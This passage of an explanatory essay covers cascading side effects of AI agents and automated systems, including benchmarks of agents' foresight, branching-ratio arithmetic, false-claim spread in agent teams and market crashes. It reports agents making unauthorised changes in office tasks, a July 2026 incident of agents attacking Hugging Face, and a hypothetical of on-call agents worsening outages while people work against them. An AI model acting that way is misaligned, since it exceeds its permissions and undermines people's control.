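GPT-5.1's sevenfold improvement is only a rise from one job to seven, and the 50 jobs are five variations on each of ten templates, so the ranking of the models probably doesn't mean much. Still, the log helped all four. It also gave the models far more to read, which raised the average cost of a job with Sonnet 4.5 from $1.79 to $3.60.

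Even with the log, the best model broke a policy or failed the job 70% of the time. Gupta and colleagues found that the models lost track of users and equipment that changed several times. Some jobs were impossible under the policies. The instructions told the models to report such cases, but no model recognised them.

Because an audit log shows an agent what has already happened, the prediction tasks are a better test of foresight. Gupta and colleagues scored them by "intersection over union", which is the number of changes that were both predicted and real, divided by the number that were predicted, real or both. For example, a model that correctly predicts five changes, wrongly predicts five more and misses fifteen scores 5/25, or 20%. GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly predicted too few changes.

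The strict scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. For example, predicting "0" where the database has "False" counts as an error. In the reverse tasks, the models chose the right tool about 80% of the time but got every detail right in only 18% to 28% of cases. Many of those errors came from giving a person's username where the system required an internal ID, a mistake that has little to do with foresight.

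### Blindness or missing information?

Gupta and colleagues use "dynamics blindness" to mean that models consistently fail to predict the hidden knock-on effects of their actions, and so break policies without noticing. They argue that the models guess from general knowledge of how such systems work and don't simulate the system at all.

The description fits the results, but the explanation is harder to establish. A model can't deduce through reasoning alone that this particular company lowers a user's clearance after the fourth item. It needs that information from elsewhere, and in this study it couldn't read the rules.

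Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues, most of whom work at ServiceNow, separated the two problems with a test called CascadeBench. They invented the database tables so that models couldn't rely on memory, and made each action set off between three and seven rules. When the models weren't shown the rules, GPT-5 scored 10% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11%. With the relevant rules in the prompt, they scored 42% and 40%. When they had to look up the rules themselves on the live system, both scored 32%.

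The results by type of effect show the same pattern. Under more lenient scoring that ignores the new values, models without the rules got 56% to 60% on effects that follow from a table's own definition, such as default settings, but almost all of these models got zero on effects that rules carried into other tables. The four models that could look up the rules got 62% to 65% on those effects.

Much of the "blindness" is therefore missing information. But 42% is still poor when the model has all the relevant rules. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues examined two cases to see why. In one, marking a supplier's invoice as fully matched set off six rules and 44 changes. The model predicted 15 of the changes and missed the new payment record that the fifth rule created. Across both cases, it predicted 75% to 85% of the changes from the first two rules, but only 4% to 11% of those from later rules.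 It also tended to assume that a rule would change one record per table when the rule actually went through a whole list. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that long chains are hard to follow even when the rules are available.

The results also depend on the age of the models. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues ran newer ones on the World of Workflows prediction tasks, again without giving them the rules. Opus 4.6 scored 40% for single actions, better than any model in the original study, but only 11% for sequences of five. Current models, which are several generations newer, may well do better, but they would still need to get the rules from somewhere.

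Some agents could learn the rules from experience. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes agents that build up a list of verified facts about the World of Workflows system. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced a list of ten entries. A manual check against the hidden workflows, which include the clearance rule, found eight fully correct and two partly correct.

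It is also unclear whether people would do better. Gupta and colleagues didn't test people, and the later ServiceNow studies also compare models only with other models. The experts who wrote the tasks could evidently predict the chains, but they had examined the rules first and designed the sequences to break policies. A competent new employee who saw only "asset assigned" would probably miss the drop in clearance, much as help-desk staff can miss the triggers behind unexpected emails. A fair comparison would give a person and a model the same tools, access to the rules and time on the job. Without that comparison, these results can't show that the weakness is unique to language models.

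Many tests of side effects leave out other systems' reactions. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 11 models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs on office tasks. These were the agent's own actions, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked it to answer an email. The scoring replays the agent's changes without any software that might react to them, so the first agent in the resolved-ticket example could get a perfect score.

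Older AI safety research on side effects proposed lowering an agent's score for changes that its task didn't require. Calculating this penalty requires predicting or observing how the outcome differs from what would have happened without the action. That was manageable in small simulated worlds. At the help desk, the penalty would miss the second ticket unless someone already knew that the status change had led to it.

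### Ways to improve an agent's foresight

The most obvious aid is a dry run, in which a system works out what an action would do without carrying it out. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (2026) describes a design with a preview step before execution, used in a business service with 85 tools. How much a preview reveals depends on what the service checks. For the resolved ticket, a basic preview would show the new status. A thorough one would also check the help desk's triggers and show the email that would go out, but neither would show the customer's automatic reply.

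Dry runs can also be wrong about timing. When two rules write to the same field, or one runs in the background while another doesn't, the outcome may depend on which finishes first. Somebody may also change a rule between the dry run and the real action. If the dry run uses a copy of the system, that copy must not be able to send real email.

An agent also has to make good use of the preview. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an accurate simulator for trying out moves in games, navigation and robot tasks. Most models did no better with it, or slightly worse. GPT-4o's average success rate fell from 40% to 36%, while GPT-5's rose from 47% to 48%. GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of tasks. Forcing models to use it lowered average scores further. These are older models, and moving boxes around a grid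 is very different from closing tickets. But the results are a reason to test whether a preview changes what an agent does.

A subscriber list is simpler. With each tool, the agent would get a list of the systems registered to react to the events that the tool causes. A service that sends webhooks must already hold the addresses it sends them to, so it could supply much of this list. In the resolved-ticket example, the list would include the notification trigger and, if the company uses one, the Workato connection. From the list, the agent would know which systems might react, but not whether each system's conditions will be met or what each system will do next. GitHub's skipped runs, for example, would all appear on it. Programs that simply watch for changes, as Bankrbot watched X for commands, might not appear. An administrator might also have good reasons not to show an agent every connection.

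Dependency maps cover more than one hop because they record which systems rely on or react to which others. ServiceNow has a database that maps servers, applications and the links between them. A company could also generate a map from its rules. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues used a program to extract from each rule's script what that rule writes. Matching this with what other rules react to would produce the possible chains, including many that never happen, because the map doesn't show whether a particular ticket meets a rule's conditions. Maps also go out of date, since whoever adds a new trigger may not update them.

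The remaining approach is to learn a model of the system from its past behaviour. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues trained open models on data from 64 simulated companies. Google's Gemma reached 92% on test cases similar to its training data, but about 41% on CascadeBench's unfamiliar tables and rules, even when the prompt included the rules. A model trained on one company's help desk could fail similarly at another company.

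In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had agents learn by experimenting on a single system with 25 hidden rules. An agent changed a field, looked for changes it hadn't made, and wrote down a rule that would explain them. After 91 to 480 experiments, depending on the model, the agents predicted the effects of new actions with scores of 76% to 90%, compared with 69% to 83% for agents that looked up the rules afresh for every question. The experimenting agents could also read the rule definitions while they learned, so this isn't evidence that experiments alone would be enough.

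Mishra and colleagues then changed the rules without telling the agents. All three models noticed changed rules and new ones, but none dropped a rule that had been switched off, even though each had tried the relevant action at least once and seen that the expected effect didn't happen. According to Mishra and colleagues, unexpected values prompted the agents to look for an explanation, but nothing in the procedure prompted them to ask why an effect was missing. If the company turned off the help desk's "resolved" emails, the agent might likewise go on assuming that customers get them.

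Experiments also have to trigger the rules they are meant to reveal. This is fine on a test system, but on a live help desk, every experiment with the notification rule sends somebody an email, and the agent may not be able to undo the effects.

### Across a company boundary

Most of these aids depend on access that covers only the company's own systems. The customer's holiday rule doesn't appear in the help desk's configuration, dry run or dependency map. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can't read the rules does no better than one that never looks them up. An agent could face the same problem inside a company if its Zendesk role doesn't let it view triggers.

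A subscriber list shows one step further, since it can include an outside system that will receive the event. For email this adds almost nothing, because the agent already has the customer's address. A dry run could cover another company's systems if that company offered its own preview and returned the result. Two business partners might agree to that, but a company can't expect it from every customer's mail provider.

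A learned model has a better chance, because it can be trained on outcomes alone, without the rules that produced them. The help desk already has a record of the notices it sent and the tickets that came in afterwards. From a few thousand of these records, the company could estimate how often a notice triggers an automatic reply, and whether that happens more in August. The ServiceNow studies didn't test this kind of forecast, because every effect they scored was inside the platform. The estimate would also be only an average, so it wouldn't show whether a particular customer is away.

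Knowing what customers do on average may be enough here. The company doesn't know which customers are on holiday, but it can safely assume that some are. Once an automatic reply arrives, the company's own rules open a new ticket and start the second agent, and the company can read those rules.

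## When does a cascade die out, and when does it grow?

The resolved-ticket example ends with the second agent's answer, but the chain could continue. The answer goes to a mailbox that still sends automatic replies, and another reply could open another ticket. Whether such a chain dies out or grows depends mostly on how many further events each event causes.

### The branching ratio

The branching ratio, R, is the average number of further events that one event causes. If R is 0.8, then 100 events lead on average to 80 more, those 80 to 64, and those 64 to about 51. For a single starting event, the expected total, including that event, is

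1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This gives 5 events at R = 0.8 and 20 at R = 0.95. When R is close to 1, a small increase, perhaps from one new trigger, can add many events. When R is 1 or more, the sum is infinite.

Most chains can be much shorter than the average of five events. Suppose nine in ten events cause nothing and one in ten causes eight more. R is again 0.8 and the average total is again 5, but 90% of chains end with the first event and the rest average 41 events. Someone who watched ten of these chains would have about a one-in-three chance of never seeing an event trigger another.

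Chains can also die out when R is above 1. Suppose each event has a 60% chance of causing two more and a 40% chance of causing none, so that R is 1.2. A chain dies out if its first event causes nothing, or if both of the events it causes lead to chains that die out. The chance q of dying out therefore satisfies q = 0.4 + 0.6q², which gives two thirds. The other third grow until something not included in this calculation stops them, such as a full disk or a person.

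### How many tickets would the holiday reply open?

The resolved ticket leads to several kinds of event, so whether the cascade grows depends on the product of the ratios around the loop. Each new ticket causes two messages to the customer, the acknowledgement and the second agent's answer. If each message has a chance p of drawing an automatic reply, and each reply opens a ticket, one ticket leads on average to 2p more. The number of tickets grows if p is above one half. If the second agent also marks its ticket "resolved", the customer gets a status notice as a third message, and the threshold for p falls to one third.

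In an invented example, the company sends 1,000 "resolved" notices, and 2% of them draw an automatic reply. Those replies open 20 tickets. If 2% of the later messages also drew a reply, each ticket would lead to an average of 0.04 more, and the total would be about 21 tickets.

But the later messages go to the 20 customers already known to be away, not to a random selection, so p could be close to 1. In that case the 20 tickets lead to 40, then 80, and the help desk has opened a total of 20,460 by the tenth round. If the mailboxes reply only once to each sender, the first round looks the same, but the loop stops after those 20 tickets.

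This breaks one of the model's main assumptions, that what an event causes doesn't depend on earlier events in the chain. The model also assumes that R stays the same, but R can fall when a mailbox reaches its reply limit, or rise when an overloaded server starts to fail. Estimating R also requires a fairly complete record of which events caused which, something researchers have attempted for financial markets.

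R doesn't measure speed either. In the nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux, R was about 1 because each message drew one reply. Two faster programs with the same R could exchange as many messages in a few minutes.

### Retries

Many programs retry failed requests. This usually helps, but it can multiply traffic when several layers of software do it at once. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, gives an example with three layers above an overloaded database: the code in the user's browser, a frontend server and a backend server. Each layer makes up to four attempts, so a single user action can lead to as many as 64 attempts (4 × 4 × 4) on the database.

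The backend sends its request to the database four times and then reports a failure to the frontend. The frontend retries its request to the backend three times, which brings the number of database requests to 16. The browser also retries its request to the frontend three times, so one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database requests.

The total reaches 64 only if every attempt fails. Each failed attempt causes one more until the limit, so the failure rate works like a branching ratio. If attempts fail independently with probability f, the average number per click is (1 − f⁶⁴)/(1 − f):

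| Share of attempts that fail | Average database requests per click |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 100% | 64 |

Retries therefore add little traffic as long as most requests succeed. But failures cause more traffic, which can cause more failures. In another of Google's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which return a second later along with the next 10,100. The server then receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, then 300 a second later, and so on. In this example, which Google acknowledges is simplified, an excess of 1% is enough to start the growth.

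The overload can also outlast its cause. Rejecting a request takes some work, so retries may keep a server overloaded even after users' own requests fall to 9,000 a second. According to Google, operators may then have to cut traffic drastically until the retries stop.

An AI agent can add another layer of retries. The software library that sends its requests may retry automatically, and the model may then call the tool again after receiving the error message. An agent that made four attempts on top of Google's three layers could cause 256 database requests, though this figure is a calculation and Google doesn't report such a case.

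Retries can also repeat an action that succeeded. Suppose the help desk sends the second agent's answer, but the help desk's confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent sends the answer again, and the customer's mailbox now has the acknowledgement and two copies of the answer to reply to.

### The $23 million book

Two programs can also drive each other to extremes when every request succeeds. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how this happened to the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. When the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy, used ones on Amazon started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost more than a million dollars each.

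Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its competitor, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a price doubles in about three rounds. Early in Eisen's observations, bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds would bring it to about $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Under the same rules, a price starting at $135 would take about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, to reach that peak.

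Each rule had a plausible purpose. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if somebody ordered one, so its price had to cover that purchase and a profit. The prices rose because the product of the two factors was above 1. With profnath charging 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, any bordeebook markup above about 0.17% would have made prices rise, though a small markup would have taken much longer to attract attention.

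On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27059 times as high. Eisen took this to mean that somebody had noticed. He could see only the public prices, so the sellers' reasons remain a guess, but the repeated ratios are strong evidence for the pricing rules.

In this loop the branching ratio was exactly 1, because each price change caused one other price change. There were still only about two price changes a day while the price doubled every three days. An alarm that counted price changes would not have gone off, but an upper limit on the price would have caught the problem weeks earlier.

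### When several controllers react to the same problem

A controller is a program that measures something and acts to keep it within a desired range. Large services use many of them, for example to restart failed servers or move traffic away from busy ones. Each can follow its rule correctly and still help cause an outage, because it reacts to conditions that other controllers are changing.

Google describes how a cascade can grow after a server crashes. A load balancer, which divides requests among servers, sends the crashed server's share to the others. As an invented example, suppose ten servers can each handle 10,000 requests a second and together receive 80,000. If one crashes, the other nine get about 8,900 each and keep working. If the total is 95,000, they get about 10,600 each, more than they can handle, and the next crash raises the share to almost 11,900. The load balancer applies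 the same sensible rule throughout. Restarting the first server may not help if it gets too much traffic as soon as it returns.

In another example from Google, an overloaded server passes requests to a standby. This relieves the first server if the standby has spare capacity, but only adds work if the whole system is overloaded. In both examples, the rule helps only if there is spare capacity elsewhere, and the controller may not check whether any is left.

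In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects AI agents to make such failures harder to handle. He is responding to Boris Tane, who has proposed putting agents "on call" and has started a company based on the idea. An agent would respond first when a service fails and contact a person only if it couldn't fix the problem. Hochstein treats such an agent as a controller and expects it to fix many problems.

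The incident he fears is hypothetical. A complicated failure begins, and instead of calling a person, the agents attempt repairs that make it worse. When people finally get involved, they have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may also have to work against agents that are still attempting repairs.

Hochstein argues that a controller has to be complex to deal with many situations, but that this complexity makes its behaviour harder to predict. He thinks better models will make the problem worse. His main recent evidence is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That incident shows agents can pursue a goal in ways people don't expect, but it wasn't a failed repair.

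Tane's proposal depends on agents recognising when a problem is beyond them. There is some reason to doubt that they can, because the models in the World of Workflows study missed every impossible job. But an agent could notice that $23 million is a ridiculous price for a book about flies, which neither seller's program could do. An agent on call might therefore stop some loops that fixed rules would continue, though it might also start loops that nobody planned for.

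### A false claim that spreads through a team

The number of events in a cascade and the size of the errors in them can grow independently. The holiday loop can open thousands of tickets without a false statement in any of them, while a fixed chain of three agents can turn a small mistake into a large one. Three recent studies of agent teams measured only what happens to errors, and they appear to disagree about whether later agents spread or remove them.

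Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a single false claim spreads. For each agent i, sᵢ(t) is the probability that it relies on the claim in round t. The probability changes from one round to the next as follows:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The parameter β is the chance that one agent passes the claim to another in a round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. For example, if β is 0.4 and an agent reads messages from two others that both rely on the claim, it has a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of adopting the claim.

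While few agents rely on the claim, its spread changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round, which plays the same role as R. The claim therefore spreads at first if βρ is greater than δ. The spectral radius ρ measures how strongly the connections between agents can reinforce a claim. For five agents, ρ is 4 if everyone reads everyone else's messages, and 2 if one coordinator exchanges messages with the other four.

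A one-way chain has a ρ of 0, so it can't meet the condition. Yet when Xie and colleagues passed a random codeword down a chain of five agents, an average of 92% of the agents had it by the end. The condition shows whether a claim can keep growing as it circulates, but a claim can travel the length of a chain without circulating. Xie and colleagues call their risk measure a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction.

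They then tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five frameworks, all the agents ended up relying on it. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. Several teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

In the two frameworks with a coordinator, a notice planted with the coordinator reached the whole team, while one planted with another agent led to infection rates of only 10% and 16%.

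These high rates come from a demanding test. The notice was in the first agent's own instructions, which it is supposed to follow, and the other agents had little reason to doubt it. When Xie and colleagues instead put a plain false claim in an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final result in most settings, but claims worded to sound authoritative usually did.

They also measured how much false material had built up before a correction. A correction at step two came after an average of 1.0 "polluted rounds", compared with 3.9 for a correction at step six. This supports correcting errors early, but the difference is partly because a later correction leaves more time for false material to build up. It doesn't show that the agents had become more resistant to correction.

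### Checking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a checker that sits between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that match the record and returns messages with claims that contradict it to the sender for correction. In its fastest mode it only labels uncertain claims, and in its strictest mode it tries to verify all of them.

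On average, the final result was free of the planted claim in 89% of runs in the fastest mode and 94% in the strictest, compared with 32% when agents simply reviewed their own messages. Some results were weaker, including one combination of framework and wording in which the fastest mode kept the claim out in only 58% of runs. The fastest mode used about 21,000 tokens for each usable, clean result, and the strictest about 58,000.

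Detecting false claims helped little unless the checker also blocked them. With blocking switched off, only 3% of runs ended without the planted claim, about the same as with no checker.

Based on the model's figures, the checker seems to slow the spread but not stop it. In the fastest mode, βρ − δ fell from 0.65 to 0.12 in LangGraph and from 0.68 to 0.15 in AutoGen. The final share of agents relying on the claim fell from around 80% to under 20%. But both values of βρ − δ are still above 0, so under this model the claim would keep spreading in a longer run.

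### When later agents correct mistakes

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors tended to shrink. They ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all the previous answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers split each answer into claims and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 1, partly by comparing the claims with reference facts and partly by asking a language model to judge them.

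In chains of three models, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last because more claims improved than got worse. From one model to the next, 35% of the tracked claims became correct, 19% became less wrong, 21% stayed wrong, 7% got worse, and 11% disappeared.

A claim that disappears can't count as a hallucination, but useful information may be lost with it. Factual accuracy fell slightly along the same chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later answers were more cautious but not clearly more accurate.

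Some of the improvement also came from changing models. Judging by each model's average score and number of answers, GPT-5.3 was always in first position in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B was always in third. GPT-5.3 also had the highest average score and LLaMA the lowest, so the effect of position is mixed up with the effect of the model.

A further test with different orders helps to separate them. Final scores ranged from 0.263 to 0.338. The two highest, 0.326 and 0.338, came from chains that ended with GPT-5.3, but both were well below the 0.42 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it went first. So reading earlier answers seems to have lowered the score, but by less than the headline result suggests.

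In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) had three agents work in turn on each of 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old models.

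Barrak defines a repair as a change from a wrong answer to a right one, and harm as the reverse. Repair rates ranged from 1.3% to 10% and harm rates from 0.25% to 1.9%. Every model had a higher repair rate than harm rate in each role. Barrak doesn't make clear whether the percentages are shares of all questions or only of those answered wrong (for repairs) or right (for harm) at the previous step.

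He concludes that simple chains do worse than a single model, and that a structured hand-off between agents prevents this. His figures don't fully support either conclusion. A simple chain of three GPT-4o agents beat a single GPT-4o on all three question sets, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. Three copies of Gemini, the strongest model, did no better than one and lost about 3 points on the logic questions.

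The structured version helped most on programming questions, where the score for three Claude agents rose from 61% to 98%. But Claude as the planner already got 96% of those questions right, compared with 54% when it worked alone. The planner comes first and receives no hand-off, so most of the gain must have come from something other than hand-offs, perhaps different instructions. Three GPT-4o agents reached a final score of 89% on the same questions, which was also GPT-4o's average as planner.

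### Why the studies disagree

The main difference is whether later agents could recognise the error. Jamshidi's models could use their own knowledge of photosynthesis, and Barrak's agents could solve the question again. Xie's agents couldn't use general knowledge to check whether a fictional team had moved its data. More reasoning wouldn't have helped them, just as it wouldn't help an agent work out one company's business rules.

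The tasks also differed. Jamshidi and Barrak asked later agents to improve or review an answer. Many of Xie's agents had to build on earlier work, for example by writing code for a design they had received. An agent writing that code may have to accept the design's assumptions to get anything done.

The studies also measured different things. Xie and colleagues followed one claim, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over many. The average error can fall while one serious error passes through unchanged, and more than a quarter of the claims in Jamshidi and colleagues' study stayed wrong or got worse. In a payment message, a correct account number matters much more than average accuracy.

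In all three studies, language models read one another's text, so every link offered some chance of a correction. Many links in a real cascade offer no such chance. If the first agent had forgotten the invoice, neither the notification rule nor the customer's mail server would have checked the false "resolved" status before passing it on.

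## What do financial markets show about machines reacting to machines?

Financial markets are the best-measured case of machines reacting to machines. Exchanges keep timestamped records of orders and trades, which regulators can demand after an accident. The trading programs in the older cases followed fixed rules and didn't use language models, so those cases can show how a chain of automated reactions grows or stops, but not what an AI agent would have done in one.

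### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC, which regulates futures, and the SEC, which regulates shares.

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, while the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand.

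The volume rule helped to create a loop:

1. The program sold contracts, and high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first ones.
2. These traders rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon began selling too.
3. Their trading with each other and with everyone else raised the volume.
4. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

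Such a loop can grow if its branching ratio is above 1. In a rough calculation, if each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading volume within a minute, the program sells another 0.09k contracts in the next minute, so the branching ratio is 0.09k. That is above 1 when k is more than about 11. The regulators didn't estimate k, and the program would have stopped at 75,000 contracts anyway.

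By 2:45 there were very few buyers left. According to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* by Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, offers to buy E-Minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. The offers closest to the current price had stayed stable for most of the day, so a program that checked only those would have missed much of the decline. High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but kept only about 200. Other firms were buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

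At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return, but we can't tell from one recovery what would have happened without it. The selling program kept following the same rule until 2:51. It sold about 40,000 of its contracts after the pause, while prices were recovering, and did much less damage once there were enough buyers.

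The pause didn't prevent a second crisis in individual shares. The sudden fall had triggered automatic pauses in many firms' own trading systems, and staff had to decide whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to continue. Many firms reduced their trading or stopped. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% in one minute and 36% at their lowest point in the next. Some other shares traded for a penny and some for $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholders that nobody had meant to trade on.

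Berman blames part of this on pauses that began at different times and worked in different ways. Each firm's safeguard was reasonable, but together the safeguards removed the buyers the market needed.

CME Group (2010) defended the mutual fund company's trades, which made up only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. But volume is a poor measure here, because it counts a contract every time it changes hands. CFTC and SEC staff also looked at the net trades of investors who were not just passing contracts on. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts and the buyers bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 contracts in that time, more than the difference between the two. That makes it a plausible main cause, although it would not have had such a large effect without a nervous market and other traders'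 reactions.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in American shares, made unintended trades for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the cause in detail. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was supposed to stop sending these smaller orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered this stop and didn't test Power Peg again.

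In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the system's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, Power Peg. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

That server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or almost 19,000 per order. The trades involved 397 million shares in 154 companies. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the part sending orders.

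From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

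Knight's technicians made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Orders arriving at those servers then also started Power Peg. This is an earlier example of what Hochstein fears, a repair that adds to a failure, although people carried out this one.

Most of the trades came from one faulty program repeating itself, so this case shows less than the Flash Crash about machines reacting to each other. But the trades still affected other firms. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some traders got worse prices as a result and some got better ones. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

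### The false Associated Press post

On 23 April 2013, somebody took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell 145 points, or about 1%, and recovered four minutes later, according to The Trade. Fox Business' *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack* puts the temporary loss at $136.5 billion.

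In 2016, U.S. prosecutors charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Syrian government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* describes the false post but doesn't name the news agency or mention the market.

Some firms' trading programs used news and Twitter posts, usually by scoring words as positive or negative, but Eric Hunsader, who runs the market research firm Nanex, concluded that people probably made the first trades after this post. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) reports that the post appeared at 1:07:50 p.m. and that the first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds later. Hunsader reasoned that most programs would have reacted within milliseconds. Programs that follow the market then joined in and made the fall steeper.

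Hunsader's explanation is reasonable, but it relies on timing alone. A program that waited for other accounts to repeat the news could also have taken 15 seconds. If he is right, the chain passed from a hacker to human readers and only then to machines. Anyone who sold at the bottom lost money even though prices recovered.

### How much trading comes from earlier trading?

The three cases are unusual events. To estimate how much trading is a reaction to earlier trading on ordinary days, researchers often use a model that the statistician Alan Hawkes published in 1971. In a Hawkes model, each event temporarily makes further events more likely:

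λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ), summed over all earlier events

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of events at time t. The base rate μ covers events with outside causes, such as trades prompted by a news report or an investor's need for cash. The function φ gives how much an event at time tᵢ raises the rate and how quickly the effect fades. The sum of φ over all later times is the branching ratio R.

If R is below 1 and the base rate is steady, the average rate is μ/(1 − R), and R is the share of events caused by earlier ones. For example, with two outside events a minute and an R of 0.8, there are ten events a minute on average, and earlier events cause eight of them. Researchers find the values of μ and φ that best fit the recorded times, without seeing which trade caused which.

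In *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) applied the model to E-Mini price changes and estimated that earlier price changes caused about 30% of them in 1998, but more than 70% from 2007 onwards. This fits the idea that automated trading made markets more reactive.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, disagreed. They allowed the effect of an event to fade much more slowly, over days as well as seconds, and found that the ratio stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. On this view, the ratio was already close to 1 before automated trading became so common, and automation mainly made the reactions faster.

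The difference matters because one outside event leads to an average total of about 3.3 events at a ratio of 0.7, but 100 at a ratio of 0.99.

Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent Criticality and Calibration Issues in the Hawkes Self-Excited Point Process Model* (2015) that changes in the base rate can produce a false result. They generated events that didn't cause each other but arrived at different rates in different periods. The model could give a ratio close to 1 even though the true ratio was 0. Similarly, if a help desk's holiday replies all arrive in August because customers are away, a model with a fixed base rate may wrongly show the replies causing each other.

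In *The Endo–Exo Problem in High Frequency Financial Price Fluctuations and Rejecting Criticality* (2019), Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette let the base rate vary and rejected a ratio of 1 for the markets they studied. That is fairly strong evidence against the highest estimates. But a slow chain of trades looks much like a slow change in outside conditions, so a very flexible base rate can also include some real reactions, which leaves the exact ratio uncertain.

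None of these estimates isolates machines reacting to machines. If two people read the false Associated Press post and sold a second apart, the model could count the second sale as a result of the first. The model also does not distinguish a person's reaction to a price change from a program's.

### Halts, price bands and order limits

Markets use several kinds of control, some of which regulators added or changed after the Flash Crash:

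| Control | What it measures | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | A fall in the S&P 500 of 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close | Usually stops trading for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% |
| Price band | Distance from a share's average price over the last five minutes | Blocks trades outside the band, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge |
| CME's stop logic | Whether waiting orders would push the price too far | Pauses trading briefly |
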